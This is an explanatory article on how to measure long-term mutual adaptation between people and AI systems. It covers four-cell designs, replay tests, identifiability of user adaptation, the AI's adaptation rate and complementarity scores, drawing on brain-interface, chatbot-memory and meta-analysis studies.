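# How to Benchmark Long-Term Mutual Adaptation Between People and AI

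## What is mutual adaptation, and why do one-session tests miss it?

Mutual adaptation, often called co-adaptation, occurs when a person and an AI system both change, each partly in response to the other. It can arise wherever someone works with the same system repeatedly, such as a writing assistant that keeps notes on its user or a robot on an assembly line. Researchers have studied it for more than twenty years, at first with robots and simple software agents. Chatbots with memory have since made it common in everyday life, but the usual tests score AI systems on tasks in a single session, which shows very little of it.

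Suppose an analyst writes a two-page sales report every Friday for ten weeks, using an assistant that keeps notes between conversations. In the first week, she pastes in the figures and gets a long draft with the totals on the second page and workings under each one. She moves the totals to the top and deletes the workings. The assistant saves notes to put totals first and leave out workings, and its next draft follows them. By week four, she types "the usual" instead of full instructions, and this works because the assistant's notes cover what that means. By week seven, she no longer recomputes the totals. They have been right every time, and checking them would take longer without the workings.

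The assistant changes its layout in response to her edits. She writes short prompts in response to its notes, and her checking lapses partly because of the new layout, which her own edits produced. This loop from her to the assistant and back is the mutual part of the adaptation. The same record also contains changes from those ten weeks that are not responses by one partner to the other. She gets faster because she knows the sales data better, the company changes its template in week five, and the provider replaces the underlying model in week eight.

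The distinction is easier to hold on to in symbols. Write $h_t$ for the way the person works in session $t$, $a_t$ for the state of the AI, including anything it has stored, and $e_t$ for outside events. Then

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t, e_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = g(a_t, h_t, e_t).$$

Adaptation is mutual when $f$ depends on $a_t$ and $g$ depends on $h_t$. If only one of these holds, adaptation is one-way. Practice enters through $h_t$ in the first equation, and the new template enters through $e_t$. The condition is counterfactual, so testing it for the person means finding out whether the analyst would have worked differently in week seven if the assistant had been different in week six. A before-and-after comparison does not answer that question. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) showed for one such experiment that data on the pair do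 not, in general, identify the person's side of the adaptation.

Most tests leave out part of this system. A one-session test has no $t+1$, though it can still detect how people and systems adjust to each other over minutes. If researchers freeze the AI, meaning they don't allow it to change during the study, $a$ stays constant and only the person can adapt. If they replace the person with a simulated user, which is a program (usually a language model) that plays the person, $h$ often stays constant instead.

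An episode is one attempt at a task, such as one draft of the report. A session is one uninterrupted period of work and may include several drafts. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines sessions similarly for conversations with chatbots. A trajectory is the series of measurements of the same person and AI over successive sessions, such as the prompts, edits, errors and saved notes from ten Fridays. A testbed is the environment in which the pair works. It becomes a benchmark once someone adds fixed tasks, a protocol and scores. One possible score is for complementarity, the amount by which the pair outperforms the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

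### Minutes, days and months

In their review of the field, *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) distinguish adaptation within an episode, across sessions, and over the life of a system in use. Within an episode, an analyst might reword a request and get a better paragraph. Across sessions, she and the assistant might settle on what "the usual" means. Over many months, her skills and her job might change. Change on one timescale can conflict with change on another.

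A brain-computer interface experiment shows this. The interface uses software called a decoder to turn recorded brain activity into commands. Abu-Rmileh, Zakkay and colleagues (2019), in *Co-adaptive Training Improves Efficacy...*, had 18 people play a spaceship game for four days by imagining squeezing a ball with their left or right hand. Day one was the same for everyone, and the two groups of nine ended it with comparable accuracy (80.1% and 75.3%). From day two, one group kept a fixed decoder. For the other group, the researchers retrained the decoder after every run, using the two most recent runs. Between the start of day two and the end of day four, accuracy fell by 2.3% on average with the fixed decoder and rose by 11.3% with the retrained one.

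Both groups lost accuracy overnight. The retrained group made up for the loss by gaining about 2.5% from one run to the next within a day, while the fixed group gained almost nothing. A test run only on day three would have shown the gain but not the overnight loss. The experiment was small, and Abu-Rmileh and colleagues excluded three volunteers who scored under 70% on the first day, so the results come from people who could already control the interface fairly well.

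*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed 24 people who talked to a voice agent with memory in ten daily sessions. How much they enjoyed a session was tied mostly to the quality of that conversation, but this quality did not carry over to the next session. The link between sessions was how well people felt the agent remembered them. When they felt better remembered, they tended to disclose more deeply the next time. These are associations in a small group, but they suggest that a benchmark that asks users how much they liked one conversation may be measuring something that does not last.

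An early measurement can also exaggerate an effect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. One group's model kept nothing from day to day, another's received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile from an intake survey. After the first day, people with either personalised model reported taking up less of the advice than the group whose model kept nothing, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. Uptake then rose in all three groups, fastest in the survey group. Based on the fitted slopes, about half of the survey group's gap had closed by day five.

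This result is tentative because the measure was exploratory and the survey group's catching up is only just significant (p = 0.046) before any correction for the number of tests. Personal information also cannot explain the memory group's gap, since that group's model had no memories on day one. Akbulut and colleagues suspect the instructions on how to personalise, which the control group's model never received. The steadier finding is that people whose model kept no memory also felt closer to it over the days and rated it more competent and more useful, at about the same rate as everyone else. This is one-way adaptation at most, since the model started every session unchanged. Ratings that rise over sessions are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that both sides are adapting.

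A person's aims also change over months. Mitchell and colleagues point out that conversational tests often assume a user has one definite goal and a static profile, and that neither assumption holds over long use. In their example, a user's messages show signs of mental-health trouble ten times. Within one conversation, these signs may reflect curiosity, but spread over ten weekly sessions, they may indicate something more dangerous. The two cases involve similar amounts of text but differ in elapsed time, which a one-session test can't capture.

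### How the AI side changes

"The AI adapted" can mean at least four different things.

| Way of changing | What is different afterwards | How long it lasts | Does it respond to this person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text of the current conversation, which the model reads before each reply | Until the conversation ends | Yes |
| Stored memory | Notes or summaries outside the model, which the system puts back into the context later | Until someone edits or deletes them | Yes |
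| Retraining | The model's parameters | Until the next round of training | Only as far as this person's data influence the training |
| Replacement by a new version | The model as a whole | Until the next release | Usually not |

The memory condition in the study by Akbulut and colleagues used one of the simplest forms of stored memory. At the end of each day, the researchers generated a summary of all the conversations so far and placed it in the model's instructions for the next session. The model's parameters did not change, so deleting the summary would erase all of the system's adaptation to its user.

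Retraining can adapt a system to one person to very different degrees. The decoders that Abu-Rmileh and colleagues retrained learned only from one person's brain activity. A general-purpose language model trains on data from many sources, so one analyst's edits will barely affect it, if the provider uses them at all.

When the provider replaces the model in week eight, the analyst's saved notes survive, but a different model now reads them and may respond to "the usual" in a way she does not expect. She then has to adapt to a change she did not cause. Unless researchers record the model version alongside the memory, they could easily mistake this for a change in the relationship between her and the AI. The literature gives little guidance on managing such changes. Moghaddam and Alipour found that papers propose ways for a system to adapt but rarely specify how anyone validates an update,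 activates it or reverses it.

### Robots, brain interfaces and "bidirectional alignment"

*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) dates the first study of mutual adaptation to 2002, when a person and a software agent played a game of guessing each other's state of mind. About one paper a year followed until 2017. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) modelled how people with a limited memory of past interaction adapt to a robot. A robot using the model could guide adaptable partners towards a better way of doing the task. The experiments suggest that such teams work more effectively than teams in which only the robot adapts, and that people continue to trust the robot.

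Early brain-computer interfaces had simple decoders and required long training from their users; later ones moved most of the learning into the software. In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) argued that the user and the decoder should both learn. They trained two men with tetraplegia for several months to race an avatar by imagined movement at the Cybathlon, a competition for users of assistive technology. Average race times fell from 139 to 117 seconds for one man and from 146 to 118 for the other, who won the final. Perdikis and colleagues call their method mutual learning and treat "co-adaptive" as a synonym. Yet they recalibrated the decoder only twice for each man, so it stayed fixed for most of the training, and they had no control group. They also note that earlier claims of mutual learning rest mostly on better accuracy, which is indirect evidence that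 the user's brain signals have changed.

Change on both sides is not always better. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a theoretical paper from 2015, argues that with the right fixed decoder, only the user needs to learn for performance to reach its optimum. That decoder is difficult to find. Amy Orsborn of the University of Washington, whose team has modelled the user and the adaptive algorithm as players in a game, describes earlier design of co-adaptive interfaces as "always ad hoc". *From Neurons to Conversation*, a 2026 review of interfaces that decode speech, warns that although adaptation on both sides can speed up learning, it can also create unstable feedback loops and make it hard to tell where an improvement came from.

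In AI research, mutual adaptation comes up in work on alignment, the effort to make systems do what people intend or value. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers often treat alignment as a static, one-way process, although people's values and goals change as they use AI. The paper reviews more than 400 papers and proposes a framework of two connected processes. "Aligning AI to Humans" means integrating human specifications "to train, steer, and customize AI". "Aligning Humans to AI" means investigating people's "cognitive and behavioral adaptations to AI" to help them understand, critique, collaborate with and adapt to it. A later workshop proposal, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), calls this "a continuous, reciprocal process of mutual adaptation".

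The framework is much broader than mutual adaptation within a single person-AI pair. It includes people who never use AI but are affected by it, and its second half would cover a course that taught users to criticise a chatbot, even if the chatbot didn't change. This breadth is fine for a research agenda, but it doesn't give benchmark designers a definite quantity to measure. The 2026 proposal still lists how to measure bidirectional alignment among its research questions.

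Some papers use the term "mutual adaptation" even more loosely. *Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) reports a "mutual adaptation rate" of 89.6% in a navigation task, against 27.2% for a one-way baseline that keeps its behaviour fixed. The "human" in that task is a neural network with a table of signals that it can update, so the result may well be sound, but it describes adaptation between two programs.

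### How much evidence there is

Kumar and colleagues aimed partly to clarify these terms. Among 77 papers, they found 26 on mutual adaptation, 19 on co-adaptation, 17 on co-learning, 13 on mutual learning and 9 on co-evolution, with some overlap. The prefix "co-" means "mutual" in some papers and "collaborative" in others, so a paper with "co-learning" in its title may only be about teamwork. They class 69 of 82 papers as two-way (the totals differ between parts of the review). This high share mostly reflects how they selected papers, because they searched for exactly these terms and largely excluded one-way studies. The search covered work published before January 2024.

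Moghaddam and Alipour searched more broadly and found far less. Of their 50 works on adaptive collaboration between people and AI, 23 use single-shot designs in which neither side adapts. The person adapts to the AI in 12, the AI adapts to the person in 8, and both adapt in 7. Only 11 of the 50 cover more than one episode, so at least 16 of the 27 works that involve adaptation are limited to a single episode.

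Seven of the 50 papers reviewed study mutual adaptation, but that doesn't mean 14% of the field does, because the two reviewers set out to cover the kinds of mechanism, not the whole literature. They collected 124 candidates by browsing conferences and journals, searching for each concept and following citations. Screening titles and abstracts left 69, reading in full left 44, and another round of citations added six. They stopped when new papers no longer added a category to their scheme. The seven papers also differ in kind, and one is a theory of how whole populations evolve together with AI rather than a study that measures a person and an AI adapting to each other.

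Researchers who studied both sides of the adaptation mostly did so with few people. In Kumar and colleagues' collection, studies from 2020 onwards averaged about 32 participants. Of the 77 papers, 15 had fewer than ten participants and 23 reported no participants.

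## How can a test separate the person's adaptation from the AI's?

Suppose the analyst's reports score 50 out of 100 in the first week and 80 in the tenth. She may have learned to write better requests, the assistant may have collected better notes, or both. Any of these could produce the same rise, because each score comes from that week's analyst working with that week's assistant. To measure how much each change contributed, researchers have to create combinations of person and AI that ordinary use never produces.

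### The four-cell design

A snapshot is a saved copy of the AI, including its memory, from a given session. Researchers who keep snapshots from weeks one and ten can pair each with someone new to the assistant and with someone who has used it for ten weeks. This gives four combinations, shown here with made-up scores.

| | First snapshot | Adapted AI |
|---|---|---|
| New person | 50 | 60 |
| Experienced person | 58 | 80 |

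Experience alone adds 8 points (58 − 50), and the AI's adaptation alone adds 10 (60 − 50). If these gains simply added up, the experienced person with the adapted AI would score 68. The actual score is 80, and the difference is the joint term:

$$80 - 58 - 60 + 50 = 12.$$

These 12 points arise only when both partners have changed. The analyst saves time by typing "the usual" only because the assistant has a note explaining the phrase, and that note is useful only to someone who types it.

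We can't assign the 12 points to either side from the arithmetic alone. If we change the AI first and then the person, the AI gets credit for 10 points and the person for 20. In the opposite order, the person gets 8 and the AI 22. A claim like "two thirds of the improvement came from the user" may therefore reflect only the order of subtraction, so reporting all three terms is safer. The joint term also depends on the test. With the same people and AI, it would be zero if the maximum score were 68.

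The four cells measure the effects of the changes but not their causes. The analyst might have copied a colleague's habit of writing short requests, while the provider happened to release a model that handles short requests well. The joint term would then be positive even though neither side had adapted to the other. Some of the 8 points for experience may also come from knowing the sales data better. A group that writes the reports for ten weeks without AI would show how much practice contributes. Another group, working with a frozen AI, would show whether people change differently when the AI changes too.

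### A person cannot be rewound

Researchers can restore the assistant's first snapshot in seconds, but they can't return the analyst to her first week. She can therefore provide only three of the four scores: one from week one, one from week ten, and one from an extra test in week ten with the first snapshot restored. The fourth score, for a new person with the adapted AI, has to come from somebody else. This newcomer lacks the analyst's experience and is also not the person the AI adapted to, so the score mixes the effects of both differences.

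The second difference can be very large. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) trained a typing interface on handwriting samples from 60 people, then tested versions trained on one person's writing on another's. The version trained on one randomly chosen writer recognised 99.5% of that writer's characters, but only 3.3%, 2.5% and 1.7% of those from three others. Guessing among the 27 possible answers would have scored about 4%. The test replayed stored samples, so the writers could not adapt and the result reflects only the AI's adaptation.

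If the analyst's assistant were even partly like this, the newcomer might score 30 with it instead of 60. The AI's gain would then be −20 and the joint term 42, while the total improvement would still be 30. The AI's adaptation would look harmful even though it had helped the analyst, the only person it was meant for.

Researchers can reduce this problem by also giving the analyst's assistant to people who have spent ten weeks with their own assistants. Comparing this group with newcomers using the same assistant shows how much general experience helps, and comparing it with the analyst shows how much personal fit helps. This partner-swap test is more common between trained agents, where it costs almost nothing.

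The test with the restored snapshot has a different weakness, which is that the person readjusts during it. When the analyst types "the usual" and the assistant does not know what she means, she starts to write full instructions again. If the test runs for an hour, much of the score reflects how fast she readjusts. The test therefore has to be short, and half the participants should use the restored snapshot before the current one and half after it.

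### Replaying what people did

Researchers can fill some cells without bringing participants back, by recording what people typed, drew or said and feeding it to a different version of the AI. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image by writing at least ten prompts for an image generator. They randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting, and used a neural network to score how similar each result was to the target.

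Jahani and colleagues then ran the prompts from the first two groups through both models. Compared with old prompts on the old model, changing only the model raised similarity by 0.0084, changing only the prompts raised it by 0.0020, and changing both raised it by 0.0164. They report the gain from using new prompts on the new model as a "prompting effect" of 0.0079, or 48% of the total. In the four-cell calculation, the joint term is 0.0164 − 0.0084 − 0.0020 = 0.0060, so about three quarters of that effect also depended on having the new model. The exact split is uncertain because the effect of changing only the prompts is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.56). Still, it makes sense that prompts written for DALL-E 3, which were 24% longer on average, would do little for a model that could not use the extra detail.

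Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, so the experiment didn't need to return people to their state before they adapted. Jahani and colleagues also regenerated the images for every combination at the same time, several weeks after the experiment, so that unannounced changes to the models could not be mistaken for adaptation. But only the people could adapt, because the models kept nothing from one prompt to the next, and participants knew this.

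*Co-adaptation in a Handwriting Recognition System* (Cheamanunkul and Freund, 2014) describes a study in which both the writers and the software changed. Fifteen people played a phone game in which they wrote the 26 letters in random order, as fast as they could while remaining readable to the software. Each person played at least 20 sessions over several days. The recogniser began with typical letter shapes from other people's writing and replaced them with shapes closer to the player's own, updating after every three to five new examples.

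Their score, the channel rate, measures how much information gets from the writer to the computer per unit of time:

$$R = \frac{H(Q) - \sum_m P(M=m)\bigl(-\log_2 P(Q=m \mid M=m)\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

Here $M$ is the letter the person intends, $Q$ is the recogniser's final judgement, expressed as probabilities over the 26 letters, and $T$ is the writing time. $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the judgements over all letters, which is about $\log_2 26 = 4.7$ bits if each letter comes up equally often. The sum is a penalty for doubt and error. It is zero if the recogniser is certain of the intended letter and 1 bit if it gives that letter a probability of one half. With a 1-bit penalty and two seconds per letter, the rate is (4.7 − 1)/2 = 1.85 bits per second. If the person writes equally readable letters in 1.5 seconds, the rate rises to about 2.5 bits per second without any change in the recogniser,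 an improvement that a plain accuracy score would miss.

After each session, the players saw their rate with the adaptive recogniser. Cheamanunkul and Freund also ran the recorded writing through a simulated recogniser that kept its original letter shapes. With this fixed recogniser, the rate was still higher in the last five sessions than in the first five (p = 0.0011), so the writers had changed. They wrote faster (p < 0.0001), but the information per letter had not measurably increased (p = 0.97). The adaptive recogniser also achieved a higher rate than the fixed one (p < 0.0006), and most of the benefit came in the first ten sessions.

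This is good evidence that both sides improved, but weaker evidence that they responded to each other. One would expect practice to make people write letters faster after 20 rounds of a game, as Cheamanunkul and Freund themselves say. They also did not report how the early writing would have scored on the later recogniser, so the joint term is unknown.

They call the simulated result a lower bound on human learning and note that a real control group would have been preferable. It may not be a lower bound, because people who played with a truly fixed recogniser would have seen different scores and might have slowed down to make themselves readable. The same problem arises in theory. In *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, Rabadi (2016) proved that learning with an adaptive decoder beats learning with a fixed one, with high probability, if the loss in the adaptive run plus a safety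 margin is below the smallest loss one could expect with the fixed decoder. The loss with the fixed decoder is generally not available from the adaptive run, because it depends on how the person would have learned under other conditions. A live control group, like the nine people who kept a fixed decoder in the brain-interface study by Abu-Rmileh and colleagues, provides an estimate of it.

Gao and colleagues used replay to look for adaptation in the user. Twelve people selected words by looking at one of eight buttons while a webcam filmed their eyes. A default interface estimated the direction of gaze after a single calibration and then stayed fixed. The adaptive interface, X2T, started out the same but kept learning from the user's backspaces, treating a deleted word as a mistake. Over the 250 selections, the default interface became less accurate, while X2T stayed steady and did better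 than the default for 10 of the 12 people.

They then had X2T learn from the webcam images from the sessions with the default interface. It did worse than it had with images from its own sessions. The default interface also did worse than X2T on the images from X2T's sessions. Gao and colleagues conclude that people had adapted specifically to X2T.

These comparisons don't justify the word "specifically". X2T might beat the default interface on any set of images because it is a better interface. To support the claim, its lead would have to be larger on images from its own sessions, which is again the joint term, and the paper reports no test of that. Head position and lighting also drift while people type by gaze, so the two sets of images could differ for reasons other than adaptation. Still, something about how people used X2T made their input easier for it to interpret in under 30 minutes.

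#### When replay is valid

Replay gives a fair score if the person would have given the same input to any version of the AI. This is true of a handwritten letter if the writer finishes it before seeing the recogniser's answer, and of a single image prompt to a model without memory. Even then, replay can only score inputs that people produced. With a different model, they would have seen a different first image and probably written a different second prompt.

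In a conversation, the condition fails from the second message onwards. Suppose the analyst's second message in week one was "Move the totals to the top". The week-ten assistant already puts them there, so replaying the message would test how it handles a request it has already met. The scores would also leave out how she would have replied to the better draft. Researchers can send her opening message to both snapshots and compare the replies, but a live person has to take over from there.

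Continuous control has the same problem, since each movement corrects the result of the last one. Liang and Kao (2022) warn in *A closed-loop emulator that accurately predicts brain-machine interface decoder performance* that the gap between offline tests and live use of brain-machine interface decoders can mislead their designers.

### Can a model of the person fill the gap?

Another approach is to keep the live interaction and estimate the person's behaviour from the data. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) describes an experiment in which 14 people used the muscles of one forearm to control a cursor and tried to follow a moving target. A grid of 64 electrodes recorded the muscle activity, and a decoder turned it into cursor velocity. Each person completed 16 five-minute trials. The decoder began every trial with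 random settings and updated them about every 20 seconds, using the latest data to reduce the tracking error while keeping the settings small.

The researchers know the decoder exactly, because they programmed it. To estimate how the person was behaving, Madduri fitted a linear regression to each 20-second window, predicting muscle activity from the target's position and velocity and from the cursor's errors. Madduri calls the fitted coefficients the user's encoder. The encoders changed during a trial, by less and less, and Madduri took this as evidence that user and decoder were adapting to each other. The fit was reasonable, with an $R^2$ of 0.75 between the cursor velocities reconstructed from the encoders and the real ones.

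Waggoner questioned this step in response to the version of the work that Madduri and colleagues published in 2026. The issue is identifiability, or whether the data can, in principle, single out one explanation among those that fit. When the decoder changes, the cursor moves differently, and the person faces different situations. The fitted encoder depends on both how the person responds and which situations came up in that window, so a change in the encoder may come from either.

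Waggoner's theorem makes three assumptions:

- The decoder changes over time.
- The next state of the task depends on the current state, the decoder, the person's way of responding and some random noise.
- Researchers estimate each encoder from a finite sample within one window.

Under these conditions, two people who respond in different ways over time can, in general, produce the same series of estimated encoders. The proof constructs a changing user who looks constant, as in this simple example with single numbers. Suppose the input $x$ is 1 at two moments in a window. One user responds with 2 both times, and the other responds with 1 and then 3. A line through the origin fitted to either user's responses has a slope of 2.

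For anyone claiming to have found adaptation, the opposite mistake is the greater worry. Take a user who never changes and always responds with $u = x^2$. In an early window, the inputs are 1 and 2, so the responses are 1 and 4. A line fitted through the origin has the slope

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 4}{1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{9}{5} = 1.8.$$

Later the decoder has changed and the inputs are 2 and 3, with responses of 4 and 9. Now the slope is

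$$\frac{2 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot 9}{2^2 + 3^2} = \frac{35}{13} \approx 2.69.$$

The estimate has risen by half, although the user still follows the same rule. Allowing an intercept, as Madduri's model does, makes the problem worse in this example, because the line $u = 3x - 2$ passes exactly through the first pair of points and $u = 5x - 6$ exactly through the second. A person who switched from one line to the other would produce the same four observations as a person who squared the input all along.

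The theorem does not rule out that Madduri's participants adapted. If a person's true response is linear, the slope stays the same whatever the inputs, apart from noise. The experiment also has evidence that does not rely on the encoders. Participants did the 16 trials in two blocks of eight, with the same set of decoder conditions in each, and their tracking error was lower in the second block. The decoder was reset before every trial to one that had learned nothing about the person, so the improvement between blocks suggests that the people changed. That change could still be ordinary practice at following a target.

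Separating the person's adaptation from the AI's matters most when the aim is to change the person. Sam Burden, a senior author of the study, suggests in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) that a rehabilitation interface could draw out muscle activity that is hard to produce when instructed. A therapist would want to know whether the patient's own muscle control had changed. According to Waggoner, the current design supports claims about the person and decoder as one system, and further claims about the person need a different experiment.

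#### Probes, constraints and longer runs

Waggoner proposes three changes. One is to add small random disturbances to the decoder, independent of anything the person has done. These create situations that the interaction would not have produced on its own. In the example, a disturbance that pushed the input to 3 during the early window would distinguish the two users, because the one who squares the input would respond with 9 and the one on the line $u = 3x - 2$ would respond with 7.

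A similar probe for the analyst's assistant would withhold one of its notes in a few randomly chosen sessions. If she wrote fuller instructions the following Friday, that would show that her way of working depends on the assistant's state, which is one half of the definition of mutual adaptation. The size of the probe is hard to choose. A very small one reveals nothing, while a large one makes the tool worse and may teach people to distrust it, adding another change to account for.

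Researchers can also restrict the explanations they will consider. In Waggoner's version, the person has a hidden state $z$ that changes over time and shapes the response:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, x_t, D_t), \qquad u_t = g(z_t, x_t).$$

With suitable limits on $f$ and $g$, the data can identify the person's side, but the answer depends on those limits. If researchers allow only rules of the form $u = cx^2$, both windows give $c = 1$ and the user correctly appears constant. If they allow only straight lines, the lines fit both windows perfectly, but the user appears to have changed. Researchers therefore need evidence other than a good fit to justify their choice of limits, such as a separate test of how the person responds over the full range of inputs.

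The last proposal is to run the experiment for longer and reset the decoder less often. This could separate adjustments that fade within minutes from those that last. Once the decoder settles, the mix of situations should also become steadier, and any further drift in the estimates is more likely to come from the person. But over weeks the person also gets tired, practises and takes on new work, so long runs need probes or control groups even more than short ones.

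### Varying how fast the AI adapts

Probes disturb the AI for a moment. Researchers can also change its whole manner of adapting and see where people end up. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, had people move a mouse to keep a circle as small as possible. The size of the circle depended on the position of the mouse and on a hidden action by the AI, which had a different goal. At each step, the AI shifted its action $m$ in the direction that lowered its own cost $c_M$, given the person's action $h$. The shift was

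$$\Delta m = -\alpha \, \partial c_M / \partial m.$$

The adaptation rate $\alpha$ had five values. At 0, the AI did not move, and at 1 it moved straight to its best reply. Each trial lasted 25 seconds, the rates came in random order, and 30 people played each version of the game.

Isa and colleagues set the game's costs so that the person's action would be −0.25 in the Nash equilibrium and +0.25 in the Stackelberg equilibrium led by the human. In the Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own action. In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the person chooses the action that works best once the AI has replied to it. People finished close to the Nash outcome when the AI adapted slowly, and close to the Stackelberg outcome, which was better for them, when it adapted fast. A likely reason is that a slow AI's action stays nearly the same while people see what a small movement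 does, whereas with a fast AI they see the effect of the movement and the reply together.

Only the rate differed between conditions, so the AI's way of adapting caused the change in people's behavior. The experiment also rules out the theory that people just followed the slope of their own cost function downhill, as the AI did, because then the rate would not have changed where they ended up. A simulated player that tried small moves in opposite directions, with time for the AI to respond, reproduced the pattern. The result agrees with earlier work on a simpler game in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023).

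The display also affected where people moved. In a second experiment, some people saw a small map of the costs at nearby positions if the AI stayed where it was. They moved closer to the Nash outcome than people who saw only the circle. If a benchmark changes its interface halfway through, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of the new display for adaptation to the AI.

A fast-adapting AI helped people in this game, but in Madduri's experiment, tracking improved more with a slow decoder than with a fast one (p < 0.001). At each update, the slow decoder moved a quarter of the way to the newly computed settings, and the fast one moved three quarters. Madduri suggests that slow updates are less sensitive to random fluctuations in muscle activity. Isa and colleagues' AI did not have this problem because it read the mouse position directly. The encoders also changed less with the fast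 decoder. Waggoner's objection could apply to that result, but not to the difference in tracking. *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning* (2026), a later thesis from the same university, also found that the decoder's adaptation settings govern how fast users learn. These findings don't establish a best rate that designers could use in another system.

The method should also work for assistants with memory, although none of these studies used one. Researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that updates its notes after every session, after every third session, or never. If the groups began to write their requests differently, the AI's adaptation would have changed the people. The AI's adaptation is easier to test, because researchers can give identical copies of the assistant different users' records and compare the notes each copy saves.

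## How should a pair's performance over time be scored?

A pair can improve every week and still do worse than the AI would on its own. A rising score therefore does not settle whether the analyst and her assistant should be working together. Complementarity, the pair's lead over the better solo performer, tests this directly. In session $t$ it is

$$C_t = P_t - \max(H_t, A_t),$$

where $P_t$ is the pair's score, $H_t$ the person's solo score and $A_t$ the AI's solo score, all on comparable tasks. Suppose the scores for the sales report are as follows.

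| | Session 1 | Session 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 60 |
| AI alone | 70 | 78 |
| Pair | 68 | 82 |
| Complementarity | −2 | +4 |

In session 1, the assistant alone would have written a better report than the pair. By session 10, the pair does better than either partner alone. If researchers had tested the assistant alone only at the start, they would have reported a gain of 82 − 70 = 12 points instead of the correct 4. The other 8 points come from the assistant's notes, which now improve its drafts even when nobody edits them.

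In session 10, "the AI alone" should mean the snapshot from that session, with its notes, working from the week's figures and a standard request. The analyst's edits produced those notes, so her past work raises the AI's solo score and lowers the complementarity. Complementarity measures only what the two gain by working together in that session, so her earlier work doesn't count toward it. Dividing the credit for ten weeks of improvement requires the four-cell design.

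*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property, which a pair has if it makes smaller errors than either partner alone. For tracking change over time, it is more useful to record the better partner's error minus the pair's error. A pair that moves from −12 to −1 on this measure has improved a great deal, even though it never meets the yes-or-no definition.

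### Both baselines move

The person's solo score also changes over time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Unaided raters got 75.1% right in the first wave and 82.7% in a later wave from the same pool, which by then had more practice. Between those waves, showing some raters search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% on the sentences the AI was least sure about. In the later wave, the same help made no measurable difference. Comparing the later aided raters with the first unaided ones would have credited the AI with an improvement that also occurred without it. Practice may not explain the whole rise, because not all the same individuals took part each time.

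A falling baseline can also make a declining pair look better. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives an example in which the pair's score drops from 90 to 85 while the person's solo score drops from 80 to 70. The pair's lead over the person grows from 10 to 15, although both are doing worse. If the AI alone scores 75 throughout, it replaces the person as the better solo performer, so complementarity stays at 10 even though the pair's score has fallen by 5 points. A benchmark should therefore report all three scores in every session it tests, along with the difference.

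Comparing group averages can show a benefit from working with AI even if many individuals would have done better without it. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) uses this kind of comparison. Teams of a person and a language model scored 0.5338 on average, against 0.4842 for the better solo benchmark, a complementarity of 0.0496, or about 10%. Both solo performers also received recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm.

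Suppose the AI scores 65 alone, while half the people score 80 alone and the other half 40. The average person scores 60, so the group benchmark is the AI's 65, and teams averaging 70 show a complementarity of +5. Comparing each pair with its own better member instead gives a benchmark of 80 for half the pairs and 65 for the other half, or 72.5 on average, and a complementarity of −2.5. A study of how particular pairs adapt needs the second calculation. It also needs several tasks per condition, because the higher of two noisy solo scores tends to be inflated by luck, which makes complementarity look too low.

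### What the meta-analyses can and cannot settle

Complementarity is less common than one might expect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the pair. The effect sizes are Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, pairs did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone ($g$ = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

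Results differed significantly by type of task (p = 0.006). Pairs did worse than the better solo performer when people chose among fixed options ($g$ = −0.27), but the estimate was positive when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image ($g$ = 0.19). With only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, that gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The analyst's report is mostly a creation task, but checking its totals is closer to choosing among fixed options.

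Relative skill mattered even more. Complementarity was positive when the person was the stronger solo performer ($g$ = 0.46) and negative when the AI was ($g$ = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, an assistant that improves with memory could overtake the person, and the pair could then do worse than the AI alone. However, these are comparisons between experiments and do not show what happens within a pair as its AI improves.

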